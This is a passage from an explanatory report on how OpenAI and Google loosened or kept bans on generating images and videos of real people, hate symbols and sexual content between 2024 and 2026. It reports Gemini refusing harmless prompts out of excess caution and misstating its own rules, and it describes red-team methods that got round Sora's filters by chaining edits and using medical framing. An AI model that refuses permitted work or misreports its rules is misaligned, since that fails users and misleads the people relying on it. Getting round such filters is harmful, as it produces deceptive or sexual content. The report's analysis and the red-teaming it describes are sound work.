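The list didn't cover private people either, and a reader commenting on Jang's post asked about "normal" figures. The model generally can't draw them from a name, so a user has to upload a photo, and the July 2025 policy page required the explicit consent of anyone in an edited photo. A user therefore needed an actor's consent to edit a photo of the actor onto a horse, but not to generate the same scene by typing the actor's name, as long as the purpose wasn't to impersonate, harass or otherwise harm. However, in its advice on image generation, OpenAI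 tells users to make sure they have permission when they generate images of real people, with no exception for famous ones.

Even for those who sign up, the opt-out works only if OpenAI can recognise them. Removing a name from the prompt wouldn't be enough, because the early version of DALL·E 3 drew famous people from descriptions alone. OpenAI would probably need to check finished pictures for the face of everyone who has opted out. It hasn't explained how it recognises these people or how often it fails to.

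Willison wondered at launch whether many people would rush to opt out. OpenAI hasn't published how many people are on the opt-out list, and there seems to be no public account of anyone opting out of ChatGPT images. TheWrap's *Protecting Your Likeness From AI* comes closest, reporting that some talent agencies sent opt-out notices for their clients, but those notices concerned Sora.

Outside tests can't establish who has opted out. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports that in October 2025, ChatGPT drew about half of the 15 public figures whom researchers asked it to place at a protest. The others might have opted out, or ChatGPT might have refused for some other reason. It did draw Vance, Harris and every candidate for mayor of New York, so presumably none of them had opted out, unless the block failed.

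The people with the most at stake objected mainly to fake video. BGR noted that Scarlett Johansson had already asked the US government to act after a deepfake video used her face without permission. In October 2025, Michigan Public (2025) reported that Hollywood studios, unions and talent agencies were concerned about Sora. In a statement about videos of Martin Luther King Jr., quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI said that public figures and their families should have the final say over the use of their likeness. In another statement, quoted by Biometric Update, the company promised stronger guardrails for people who hadn't opted in.

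That principle fits poorly with the opt-out for images, under which a person has no control until they find the form. OpenAI told CJR that it had stricter rules for Sora because hyperrealistic video and audio raise concerns about likeness, misuse and deception. Photorealistic images raise the same concerns, though a fake speech is probably more damaging than a fake photo.

### Rivals and accusations of censorship

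Some reporters doubted that Jang had given all of OpenAI's reasons. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* points to commercial competition from xAI's chatbot Grok 3, which placed almost no restrictions on images. OpenAI did have a reason to care, because a product that refuses popular requests loses users to one that doesn't. But the article cites no document or employee to show that Grok influenced the decision.

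The launch was a commercial success. UTS cites a claim that ChatGPT gained a million users in an hour, but the craze at the time was for pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli, so that growth is little evidence of the value of allowing images of celebrities.

The evidence for the political explanation is the timing of the change. TechCrunch's *OpenAI peels back ChatGPT's safeguards around image creation* reports that it followed years of conservative complaints that technology companies were censoring people. Earlier in March, the Republican congressman Jim Jordan had sent OpenAI, Google and other companies questions about possible collusion with the Biden administration to censor AI-generated content. Meta and X had also loosened their policies on controversial topics.

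Jordan's questions can't have started the shift, because OpenAI had already announced in February that it would train ChatGPT to refuse fewer topics. The wider political pressure was older and could have influenced both decisions. In an earlier statement to TechCrunch, OpenAI denied that politics had motivated its changes to content moderation. It cited a "long-held belief in giving users more control" and said that its technology had only recently become good enough for sensitive subjects. Jang made the same claim about technical progress, and the same evidence is missing here.

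The election calendar may have mattered too. OpenAI had called its refusals to generate images of real people "especially important in an elections context", and in March 2025 the next US midterms were more than a year and a half away. These explanations are compatible with each other and with Jang's reasons being sincere, but what was published at the time doesn't show how much each one mattered.

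### The rule in late 2026

OpenAI has since released generators that make more convincing fakes possible. It launched ChatGPT Images 1.5 on 16 December 2025. *Megérkezett az új ChatGPT Images* (2025), the Hungarian edition of its announcement, advertised precise edits that preserve details such as people's appearance. Images 2.0 followed in April 2026, with safeguards based on those of Images 1.5, and Images 2.5 followed in September.

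OpenAI warned that the greater realism of both 2026 models could allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, including political and sexual ones, and said that such images break its policies. In its main documents, the company now focuses on deception and consent and no longer mentions the opt-out.

| Date | OpenAI document | Rule on depicting real people | Opt-out for public figures |
|---|---|---|---|
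| March 2025 | GPT-4o system card | Adult public figures allowed, with safeguards | Offered |
| July 2025 | Policy page for images and videos | No impersonation or harassment; consent needed to edit photos | Offered through a form |
| April 2026 | Images 2.0 system card | Convincing deepfakes break policy | Not mentioned |
| September 2026 | Images 2.5 system card | Convincing deepfakes break policy | Not mentioned |
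| November 2026 | Usage policies | No use of a likeness without consent if it could confuse authenticity | Not mentioned |

The likeness rule in the last row predates the current version of the policies. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists that month's changes, and none concerns likeness or public figures. Read literally, the rule requires users to get a public figure's consent for any picture that people could mistake for a real photo, but not for an obvious cartoon. As written, it gives public figures an opt-in for deceptive pictures, which is stronger protection than the opt-out of March 2025. OpenAI still can't verify consent from a prompt, and it hasn't published a figure for how often fakes of public figures get through. In its tests of Images 2.5, OpenAI puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in the same category as religious satire and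 attempts to trick the system.

By the 2026 midterms, OpenAI had moved far from blanket refusals. In 2024 it said that ChatGPT refused to generate images of real people, including politicians. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) contains no such general refusal. Its 20 October update describes a rule about style instead. When a user asks for a picture that depicts election interference or might discourage voting, ChatGPT produces a cartoon-like illustration, so that people are less likely to mistake it for evidence. Campaigns still may not use OpenAI's tools to mass-produce images for or against a candidate. The style rule is much narrower than the old ban, and it covers the kind of fake photo that the March 2025 list left to a general policy on deception. But it applies only to pictures about elections and voting, so ChatGPT wouldn't necessarily turn the senator with the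 envelope into a cartoon.

It is unclear whether the opt-out from ChatGPT images still exists. CJR described the form as available in October 2025, but OpenAI's later policies and system cards don't mention it. ChatGPT's current help page on images explains how to report an image but offers no way to prevent one from being made.

OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes how anyone can also ask the company to keep personal information out of ChatGPT's answers. The page doesn't mention generated images, and the process is a poor substitute for the opt-out Jang described, under which a public figure only had to say no. Applicants must prove their identity, link to chats that contain the information and explain why it is inaccurate, excessive or no longer appropriate. OpenAI then weighs each request against freedom of expression and the public interest,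 and a public role can count against the applicant.

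## How did video generators replace a ban on real people with consent rules?

OpenAI relied on consent more heavily in video than in images. Public figures had to opt out of appearing in ChatGPT's images, whereas the Sora app, released in September 2025, was supposed to show living people only if they had agreed first. OpenAI reached that rule in stages and had loosened it by March 2026, a month before it closed the app.

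| Date | Who could upload a photo of a person to Sora? | How else could a real person appear? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | A small group of testers | No approved way |
| September 2025 | Nobody, in the new app | By enrolling their own face and voice |
| March 2026 | Users who stated that the people shown had agreed | By enrolling their own face and voice |

OpenAI's written policy required permission at all three stages. The stages differed in what someone had to do to show that permission existed.

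### The likeness pilot of 2024

When OpenAI released Sora on 9 December 2024, subscribers could make videos of invented people from text, but only "a small group of early testers" could upload a photo of a real person and animate it, according to OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024). Associated Press' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024) made the ban sound wider than it was by reporting that most users couldn't depict people at all. A user in the forum thread *Sora not allowing image with 'people'* describes occasionally getting new videos of people and being refused only after uploading a picture.

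The upload rule was still coarse. According to the error message in the thread, users' accounts did not support "uploaded media containing people", and the rule also blocked pictures of people ChatGPT had invented. One user had animated several such pictures the day before and couldn't work out what had changed.

OpenAI called the testers' access a likeness pilot and listed it under future work in the Sora system card. It wanted to learn how much users valued the feature and to adjust the safeguards. Testers couldn't upload images of minors and saw reminders of the rules. OpenAI moderated their uploads strictly and watched for patterns of misuse. It planned to admit more users as its defences against deepfakes improved.

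The evidence OpenAI published with this plan predates the pilot. Over nine months, more than 300 artists and other early users in over 60 countries had made more than 500,000 requests, an average of roughly 1,700 each. Artists described animating a photo or video of a real person as a powerful creative tool. This is decent evidence of demand among professionals, who had more to lose from abusing the system than an anonymous subscriber would.

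The red teaming gave OpenAI a reason for caution. Between September and December 2024, testers in nine countries produced more than 15,000 generations, some from uploaded images of public figures. They found that later edits could turn a harmless upload into erotic, violent or deceptive content. They also used the most worrying result of one attempt as the starting image for the next, which got them content that no single prompt would produce. A filter that inspects only the original photo will miss this kind of attack. OpenAI strengthened its filters in response but didn't publish how often the attack worked before or after.

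These sources showed that people wanted the feature and that determined testers could abuse it, but not how often ordinary users would abuse it. A pilot might have measured that. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the pilot's results, its length, the number of testers or how many videos the company removed. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) mentions "learnings from Sora 1" without reporting what OpenAI learned about likeness.

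Sora 2 arrived less than ten months after the pilot began, and its app accepted only photos without people, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). OpenAI might have set this limit because the pilot had gone badly, because it wanted to be careful with a more realistic model that also generated speech, or because it preferred the new system it had built for real people.

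### How people enrolled in Sora 2

OpenAI launched Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with an invitation-only iPhone app for making and sharing short videos. According to the system card, OpenAI would block videos of real people, except users who had consented through a feature called cameos, which the company later renamed characters.

The Sora team first used the feature among themselves for several months. OpenAI then opened the app to all its employees a week before the public launch. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) reports that colleagues were making new friends at the company because of it. This tested whether people enjoyed the feature, but it was a poor test of abuse, since employees who misuse a colleague's likeness have to see that colleague and their manager at work the next day.

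To enrol, a person made a single video and audio recording in the app. In Platformer's *OpenAI launches a social network*, the reporter had to recite numbers to the camera and move their head as instructed. The resulting likeness had a surprisingly good face and body, but the voice sounded right only some of the time.

The recording gave the model material to copy and also served as an identity check. OpenAI didn't explain the check in detail, but its logic is fairly clear. Someone with only a photo or old clip of a classmate can't make the classmate recite the right numbers or turn their head on request. Passing the check is therefore good evidence that a live person with that face took part. It doesn't rule out a convincing real-time face swap, or a boyfriend who pressures his girlfriend into making the recording.

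Enrolled users then chose who else could put them in videos. OpenAI's *Characters* lists four settings:

- only me
- people I approve
- mutuals, meaning users who follow each other
- everyone

A person who let "everyone" use their likeness in Sora gave strangers permission to make scenes the person knew nothing about. 9to5Mac's *When people create Sora deepfakes of you, you can now set limits* reported that owners at first had almost no control over what others did with their likeness, and that users could make people express political views opposite to their own. OpenAI soon let owners write restrictions, such as a ban on political commentary or on a particular word. It also added a strict mode, which applied tighter limits to users the owner didn't follow. Strict mode limited embarrassing scenes and large changes to a person's appearance, and kept traits such as religion or gender presentation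 broadly the same. OpenAI published no test of how reliably Sora applied these restrictions.

An owner could withdraw another user's permission at any time. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) adds that owners could see every video containing their character, including other people's unpublished drafts, and could delete or report any of them. Without access to drafts, the victim of a humiliating private video might never learn that it exists. Axios reported that owners also received a notice when someone used their likeness and could approve the use, but OpenAI's pages describe owners approving people rather than individual videos.

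OpenAI described revoking access and removing videos as separate actions, so revoking access probably prevented new videos but left the old ones for the owner to delete. The owner's powers applied only within the app, so deleting a video did not remove copies on other sites. OpenAI blocked downloads of drafts that contained a character and watermarked published videos, but 9to5Mac noted that some users quickly found ways to remove the watermark.

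Later that autumn OpenAI extended the feature to pets, toys and drawings, which users could add with a short clip. eWeek's *OpenAI Brings Character Cameos to Sora* mentions that the celebrity-video company Cameo had just sued OpenAI over the name.

### People who never enrolled

Sora's opt-in rule treated anyone who had not enrolled as having refused. OpenAI still had to enforce that refusal, but it had no recordings of these people.

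The ban on uploads was the main protection for private people. Famous people were harder to protect because the model could depict them without an upload. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports that users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not opted in, before OpenAI strengthened its guardrails.

Only people who had created a character of themselves could use the tools for finding and deleting videos. Anyone else would typically learn of a fake when a friend sent it to them, and could then report it. To get the list of videos, they would have had to give OpenAI a recording of their face and voice. Even then, the list covered only videos that used their character, so it presumably left out lookalikes made from text descriptions.

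OpenAI never extended the general consent system to programmers who used Sora through its API, the interface for building Sora into other products. OpenAI's *Video generation with Sora* states that the API couldn't generate real people and rejected input images with human faces. The API also blocked reusable characters with a human likeness by default, though business customers could ask whether they were eligible for an exception. OpenAI gave no reason for keeping the category ban for the API. One likely reason is that the permission settings and the list of videos were part of the Sora app, so every outside company would have had to build its own version.

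### March 2026: taking the uploader's word

The enrolment requirement made it hard to animate a family photo. In September 2025, the mother from the first section couldn't have uploaded her birthday photo to the Sora 2 app. She and her brother could each have enrolled by making a recording, but her son couldn't, because OpenAI barred children under 13 from its products.

By 23 March 2026, OpenAI let a user upload a photo of real people after attesting that the people in it had consented and that the user had the rights to it. In a post that day, OpenAI presented this as a way to allow more creative expression and connection while it continued to strengthen the guardrails. In the post, OpenAI gave no figures on misuse or demand and didn't say when the feature started.

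To partly make up for the weaker proof of consent, OpenAI set stricter limits on videos made from uploaded photos than on videos with characters, and still stricter limits if the photo showed children or young-looking people. Shared videos always carried a watermark. However, the post describes people reviewing and deleting videos made by others only for videos with characters. Nothing in it suggests that the brother would have been notified or could have opened his sister's draft.

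A recording is much stronger evidence of consent than an attestation because it comes from the person depicted rather than the person who wants the video. Someone who plans to humiliate an ex-partner will tick the attestation box about as readily as someone making a birthday greeting, so the tick does little to distinguish them.

In an invented example, users want to animate photos of 1,000 people, 900 of whom have agreed. If users only have to tick a box confirming consent, nearly all of them do, including most of those who don't have it. Requiring a live recording from the person in the photo stops almost all the users without consent, but two thirds of the people who agreed never get around to making one.

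| | Uploader ticks a box | Person depicted makes a recording |
|---|---|---|
| People who agreed and can appear | 891 of 900 | 300 of 900 |
| People who did not agree but can appear | 90 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Share of those appearing who did not agree | 9.2% | 0.3% |

With these numbers, the tick box barely improves on the 10% that the developer would get by asking nothing. The recording is much safer but loses 600 harmless videos, including all those of a grandmother who doesn't have the app. Which method is better depends on how harmful the 90 videos are, and that depends on how well the other filters catch nudity, violence and fraud. OpenAI's tighter filters for attested photos therefore make sense, although the company did not publish the figures needed to fill in the table for Sora.

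Consent can also be limited or temporary. The brother might agree to a birthday video but not to one in which he appears drunk, and he might change his mind after a new employer sees it. A character's owner could use the settings to rule out drunken scenes, and could revoke access after a change of mind. An attestation only records someone else's statement that the person consented, without any conditions.

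Ren (2026), in *Consent as Continuing Governance*, argues that the limits on a person's permission should stay attached to each later use. Ren tested whether five chat systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, could apply such limits to pictures of one consenting researcher. In the prompts, a fictional company's marketing team asked to use the researcher's likeness. Some prompts included a record showing that the researcher had agreed, refused, withdrawn consent or agreed only to a different purpose. Others included no record, or only the company's claim that it had verbal permission.

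When the prompt included the rule that valid permission was necessary, the systems allowed all 60 authorised requests in the main test and none of the 300 unauthorised ones. Without the rule, they allowed 12 of 75 unauthorised requests. Ren's test covered only one face, and the systems wrote decisions or text instead of generating video. Still, the results suggest that a model can apply a consent record quite well if a developer supplies both the record and the rule, and that obtaining a true record is harder. Ren's scheme treats a claim of verbal permission as a reason to ask for verification, whereas OpenAI accepted Sora's attestation, which was much the same sort of claim.

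### The closure of Sora

On 24 March 2026, the day after it published those rules, OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April as the last day of the app and website and 24 September as the end of the API.

Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* gives commercial reasons for the decision. OpenAI faced stronger competition from Anthropic and Google, and it wanted to narrow its focus and free up staff and the large amount of computing power that Sora used. Downloads had fallen 45% by January, according to a TechCrunch figure that Axios cites. A planned deal in which Disney would license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion ended with the app, before any money was paid. OpenAI said the research team would continue to work on simulating the physical world, for use in robotics.

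The Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) mentioned the criticism of Sora's deepfakes as background but quoted no one from OpenAI who gave it as a reason for the closure. Moderation costs and bad publicity may have made the app less attractive to keep. But there is no good evidence that the consent rules failed badly enough to force OpenAI to close it, and the closure doesn't show that they worked either.

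The Sora app's shutdown ended the experiment with attested consent only about a month after OpenAI described the rule. The company said it would permanently delete users' Sora data after any final export period. Unless OpenAI kept summary figures and publishes them, nobody will be able to compare how often people misused attested photos with how often they misused enrolled characters.

### Google's narrower version

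Other video tools have kept self-enrollment. In July 2026, Google added personal avatars to Vids, the video editor in its office software. Users provided a selfie and a short voice recording, and Bonggolto (2026) reported in *Google Vids just became a far more capable video maker* that Google restricted avatars to the account holder's own likeness. This is narrower than Sora's character system, which let owners share their likeness with friends or everyone. The restriction avoids most disputes about how friends may use someone's likeness, but it also rules out the group videos that made Sora popular with its testers.

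Google has since made avatars easier to create. Mehta (2026), in *Creating your own avatar in Google Vids just got a lot easier*, described a new option in early November that works from an uploaded photo and replaces a longer process. Two weeks later, Google (2026) made personal avatars free for everyone, again with a selfie and a voice recording. People can easily take a photo from someone else's profile, so a rule that limits users to their own likeness needs a further check that the face belongs to the account holder.

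Google's video service for businesses filters people by age and fame instead, so it rejected the artist's photos described in the first section despite the signed licence. Sora's characters feature let its own users avoid this problem by exempting famous people who enrolled from the block on public figures.

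## How did Google reopen images of people after switching them off?

In early February 2024 Google added an image generator to its chatbot, Gemini, and let users ask for pictures of people. Three weeks later it switched that ability off for everyone, for reasons that had little to do with deepfakes. Google began restoring it in stages in August 2024. By 2026 Gemini would edit photos of real people, which goes well beyond what Google allowed when it first lifted the pause.

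### Why Google paused

Google paused Gemini's images of people on Thursday 22 February 2024. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that Gemini had gone viral that week for historically inaccurate images, which showed people of various ethnicities and often downplayed or ignored white people. On 23 February, in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, senior vice president Raghavan (2024) blamed two faults.

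The first fault came from an attempt to avoid bias. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning failed to allow for prompts that call for someone specific, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting. The second fault was that the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and rejected some harmless prompts, wrongly treating them as sensitive. A user who asked for a particular group could get the wrong people or no picture.

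OpenAI's diversity technique for DALL·E 2 applied only when a prompt didn't specify race or gender. That condition works for a prompt about a veterinarian, but not for historical prompts. A prompt for a tenth-century Viking crew doesn't specify race, yet most users would expect a particular kind of crew. The system has to account for what a prompt implies as well as what it states.

In his post, Raghavan mentioned depictions of real people only as one of the problems Google had tuned Gemini to avoid. He gave no figures for either fault and didn't explain why the model had become more cautious.

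The pause was much broader than the faults, and blocked even a picture of two invented people on a park bench, which Gemini may have drawn well. Google could quickly switch off all images of people, whereas a filter for historical errors would have had to make the same distinctions that the model had just got wrong. The pause stopped the inaccurate pictures, but Gemini refused even more requests during it.

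In July 2026, Google again switched off image generation, this time in just one product. It withdrew the feature from Google Earth a day after announcing it, according to *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026). Google had seen professionals put the feature to good use, but other people were sharing screenshots of generated images that appeared to break its policies. Google planned to bring the feature back with stricter safeguards.

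### Did Google's tests address the faults?

After the 2024 pause, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff better launch processes and "robust evals and red-teaming", according to a memo quoted by Michigan Public. Images of people began to return six months later with a new model, Imagen 3. According to *New in Gemini*, Google offered them first to paying subscribers and business customers, in English only. It still excluded "photorealistic, identifiable individuals", depictions of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes.

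Free users waited longer. In October 2024 they got Imagen 3 without the ability to generate people. That feature required a subscription, which cost $19.99 a month according to PetaPixel's *Google's Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024). Li's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* found in February 2025, about a year after the pause, that the feature worked on some free accounts.

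In its August announcement, Google mentioned technical improvements, better evaluation sets and red teaming, but gave no results. The technical report *Imagen 3* (2024) has more detail. In one test, Google generated 100 images for each of 140 professions and used classifiers to estimate the age, gender and skin tone of the people in them. In another, it generated images from generic prompts for people and counted how often all the images for a prompt fell into the same group.

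| Measure | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Profession images with the lightest skin tones | 71% | 59% |
| Profession images of people who looked female | 30% | 36% |
| Generic prompts that produced only one apparent gender | 50% | 15% |
| Generic prompts that produced only one band of skin tones | 26% | 20% |

These are real improvements in diversity, but a lack of diversity hadn't caused the pause. A system that made every group of people diverse, including the Viking crew, would have scored very well on all four measures.

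The comparison with Imagen 2 doesn't help much either. Google had built the Gemini feature on top of Imagen 2 and then tuned it. Imagen 2 gave most people light skin in these tests, so the overcorrection probably came from what Google added for Gemini. The report says Google also reviews each application separately, but includes no results for the Gemini app.

In the one test that addressed the first fault, Google looked for mismatches between the people in a picture and the group the prompt had asked for, whether the prompt named the group or implied it through history or culture. Google reported only that "the model matched user expected behavior", without giving the number of prompts or failures. Its red teamers also looked for historical inaccuracies, but Google didn't publish their results.

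There is even less evidence that Google fixed the second fault, refusing harmless requests. *Imagen 3* acknowledges that a model could comply with every safety policy by refusing all requests but would then be useless, yet it doesn't report how often the model refuses harmless ones. Google could have run a few hundred historical prompts and a few hundred harmless ones through the February and August versions of Gemini, then reported how many pictures were wrong and how many requests each version refused. It may well have done something like this internally, but outsiders had to take its word that it had fixed the problem.

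### Letting developers decide

Google took a different approach with companies that build its models into their own products. When Google Cloud made Imagen 3 available to approved business customers in August 2024, it described a setting that controlled the type of people the model could generate. Google has since used several versions of this setting.

| Interface | No people | Adults only | All ages | If the developer sets nothing |
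|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3, 2024–25 | `dont_allow` | `allow_adult` | `allow_all` | Adults only |
| Veo video models on Google Cloud, 2025 | `disallow` | `allow_adult` | `allow_all`, with Google's approval | Adults only |
| Gemini image models on Google Cloud, 2026 | `ALLOW_NONE` | `ALLOW_ADULT` | `ALLOW_ALL` | The model decides |
| Gemini image models through Firebase, 2026 | No setting | No setting | No setting | People allowed |

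The setting moves part of the decision from Google to its customer, who usually knows more about how people will use the product. A publisher of picture books needs children in its images, while an estate agent's tool for furnishing empty rooms doesn't need people at all. Google can't easily tell from a prompt which kind of product it came from. But the customer is still choosing between bans on whole categories, and a publisher that chooses "all ages" also takes on more responsibility for what its users make.

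Google required approval for some choices, at first even for generating images of adults. Rival117, a developer on a Google forum, objected that a generator that couldn't draw adults was useless as a general-purpose tool. Another developer, in *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, reported that every request failed even after they had approval for adults.

The rule requiring approval for videos of children also covers old photos of people who are now adults, because the age setting concerns how old people look in the picture. In *Request allowlist access for Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a documentary company asked in July 2026 for permission to animate childhood photos of women who are now mothers and grandmothers, even though the women are old enough to consent.

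Google also limits the customer's choice by region. In Europe, the Middle East and North Africa, Veo 3 and 3.1 are restricted to the adults-only setting, and according to the forum reply to matstops, the older Veo 2 defaults to "no people". A developer in Sweden reported in *Request allowlist access for Veo 3.1 person generation* that Google's system rejected the adults-only value as "currently not supported", although it was the only value the documentation allowed in that region.

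The defaults matter because many developers never change them. In 2025, Imagen's default allowed images of adults but not children, and no setting allowed celebrities, according to *Configure responsible AI safety settings*, a copy of Google Cloud's documentation. Google Cloud's *Veo* listed the same default for video. By April 2026, Google's image models had a separate setting for "prominent people", which allowed celebrities by default. Choosing "no people" overrides that setting. It is unclear how the "prominent people" setting interacts with Google Cloud's filter for photorealistic celebrities, which may still block some of these images.

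The person setting has disappeared from Firebase, Google's platform for app developers. Google scheduled all Imagen models to shut down on 17 August 2026, according to *Imagen से Gemini Nano Banana मॉडल पर माइग्रेट करना*, the Hindi edition of Firebase's migration guide. The English edition, *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")*, lists the person setting as "not supported" for the replacement models, which allow people by default. An estate agent who wants empty rooms now has to ask for them in the prompt or check the finished pictures.

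### Editing photos of real people

Google's consumer rules changed most with Nano Banana, a Gemini image model released in August 2025. A year earlier, Google had excluded photorealistic images of identifiable people. Now a user could make a convincing photo of their sister in a new coat, and Google advertised this ability. Android Authority reported that Google had concentrated on keeping a person's likeness consistent while users changed the person's clothes or surroundings.

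Gemini still applied the old rule for a while when users asked for someone by name. In September 2025, Digital Camera World's *Google's AI refuses to generate deepfakes unless you give it a photo* reported that Gemini refused to make a picture of Donald Trump, saying it couldn't create images of recognisable people. After the reporter uploaded Trump's official portrait, it produced a recognisable image of him. As this case shows, a chatbot's description of its own rules is poor evidence of what the system will do. ChatGPT's written rules were almost the reverse of Gemini's behaviour, since users could name a public figure but needed consent to edit a photo.

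Google released two more models, Nano Banana Pro in November 2025 and Nano Banana 2 in February 2026 (Raisinghani, 2026, *Nano Banana 2*). *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025) describes an outside test in which the Pro model illustrated false claims about politicians.

In April 2026 Google let users generate images of people they knew without uploading a photo. heise online's *Google Photos & Nano Banana 2* reports that Gemini could find people close to the user in their Google Photos collection and put them in new images. The user first had to give Google access to the collection, which is not the same as consent from the people pictured. In May Google brought likeness-preserving generation to video with a model called Gemini Omni, as Digital Camera World's *Nano Banana went viral* describes. Constantin's *Google makes Gemini's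 personalized image generation free for all US users* (2026) reports that in June the company removed the charge for images based on users' personal data.

### The rules in 2026

Google no longer appears to have a blanket rule against images of public figures. Its help page for the Gemini app, *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps*, suggests trying hairstyles on yourself and making memes, and contains no rule about famous people. Google's general policies still apply, and BGR's *Google's Nano Banana Is Highlighting A Big Problem With AI Image Generation* notes that they forbid impersonating someone without consent, though critics want Google to do more. For video, Google's *Generate videos with Gemini Apps* requires users to have rights to the images they upload and forbids videos meant to deceive, harass or harm. Google's business video service is stricter about famous people.

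The help page for images has no general ban on depicting children either, although Google's policies forbid sexualising them. The mother from the first section could try to edit her birthday photo in Gemini, but a filter might still stop her. Agentpedia's *Why Gemini Omni Flash refuses your clips* reports that Google doesn't support uploading and editing images of minors with Omni in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, so she couldn't use the photo with that model if she lived in Madrid.

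Google also limits what under-18s can do with its image tools. In December 2025 it let those with Workspace accounts, which schools and businesses use, generate pictures, but not edit them directly or use uploaded ones (Google, 2025). In March 2026 it let under-18s generate pictures with the newer Nano Banana 2 model but kept editing for adults, so a pupil can ask for an invented classroom but shouldn't be able to alter a photo of a classmate (Google, *Introducing Nano Banana 2 in the Gemini app*, 2026).

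People can complain to Google if another user has generated or altered their likeness in the Gemini app. To do so, they must be at least 18, have a personal Google account, and live where Google offers selfie verification.

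## Which other bans were narrowed, and which were kept?

By late 2026, OpenAI had also relaxed some of its broad rules on hate symbols, sexual content, living artists' styles and children, and kept others. It had added a restriction on images about biology after its image model became accurate enough to need one.

### Hate symbols

OpenAI at first kept hate symbols out of its generators partly by removing images of some of them from the training data for DALL·E 3 and Sora. A model trained on few images of swastikas will probably draw them badly for any user, whether a historian or a neo-Nazi.

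In March 2025 OpenAI began allowing ChatGPT users to make pictures with hate symbols for criticism, teaching or other neutral purposes, unless the pictures clearly praised or supported an extremist cause. It kept stronger protections against extremist content for users it believed were under 18.

In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Jang argued that a complete ban on symbols such as swastikas could "erase meaningful conversations and intellectual exploration". Jang wrote that OpenAI was still working on methods to recognise harmful uses when it relaxed the rule.

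OpenAI relaxed some related rules in the same launch. ChatGPT had refused to make a person in a picture heavier, or to make their eyes look more Asian. Jang pointed out that those refusals implied there was something offensive about being heavy or Asian. OpenAI also loosened its rules on violence, generally allowing it in artistic or fictional pictures but trying to block photorealistic gore in some contexts.

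A checker can rarely tell the context of a symbol from one picture. For example, a teacher might ask for a realistic photo of a Berlin street in 1936, with swastika banners on the buildings, for a history lesson, but a Nazi sympathizer could use the same picture on a profile page.

Text is easier to label than a picture. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October version of the company's published rules for how its models should behave, includes an example in which a user asks for a piece of extremist propaganda and an explanation of why it is harmful. An answer that quotes the propaganda passes only if it labels it as propaganda. A chatbot can put the label and the quotation in the same answer, but a picture usually gets its label later, from a caption or a museum wall, and anyone can copy the picture without the label.

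A checker can also read the conversation, but someone who wants the banners for the wrong reasons can type "for a history lesson" just as the teacher can. OpenAI's rule blocks only clear endorsement, so it allows most doubtful cases. Applied as written, it should block a recruitment poster with a heroic stormtrooper and allow the Berlin street scene, whoever asks for it.

### Sexual content and the adult mode

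OpenAI also added exceptions to its rule on adult sexual content but kept the general ban. In the first draft of its Model Spec, which it announced in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI told models not to respond with "NSFW" (not safe for work) content. Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content* quotes the definition, which covered anything inappropriate "in a conversation in a professional setting", such as erotica, extreme gore and slurs.

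The February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) barred erotica and extreme gore in text, audio and images, except in scientific, historical, news, creative or other suitable contexts. By October, OpenAI had replaced "creative" with "artistic", which may be slightly narrower.

These exceptions were a change for images, since in 2023 OpenAI had listed medical nudity among the harmful outputs it found in the early version of DALL·E 3. Under the 2025 wording, an anatomical picture for a medical student would seem to qualify as scientific. The exception is also an obvious target for abuse, because Sora's red teamers had used medical settings to weaken its safeguards against sexual content.

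In September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI separated "Root" rules, which nothing can override in any conversation, from a lower level called "System". The October Model Spec puts the rules on hateful content and on sexual content involving minors at Root, and the erotica rule at System. Developers and users rank below both levels, so they can't switch off any of these rules. But the System rank presumably left OpenAI free to lift the erotica rule for some users, such as adults who had proved their age.

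OpenAI had been considering whether to allow some sexual content since the first draft of its Model Spec. In May 2024 a spokesperson told Quartz that the company had "no intention to create AI-generated pornography" but wanted to explore conversations about sexuality in age-appropriate contexts. In the February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI reported that users and developers supported a "grown-up mode", and promised to take a hard line against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. In October 2025 chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would let verified adults generate erotica.

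OpenAI planned to launch this adult mode in December 2025, then moved it to the first quarter of 2026. In March, it postponed the launch a second time because it had higher priorities, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again* reports. Later that month, it shelved the mode indefinitely.

Press reports give several reasons for that decision, all of which may be true. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) puts the objections of those three groups first. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) adds that OpenAI wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. TechSpot, which contrasts ChatGPT with the "Spicy" mode of xAI's Grok, reports that OpenAI said it was refocusing on other products, the same reason it gave for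 closing Sora.

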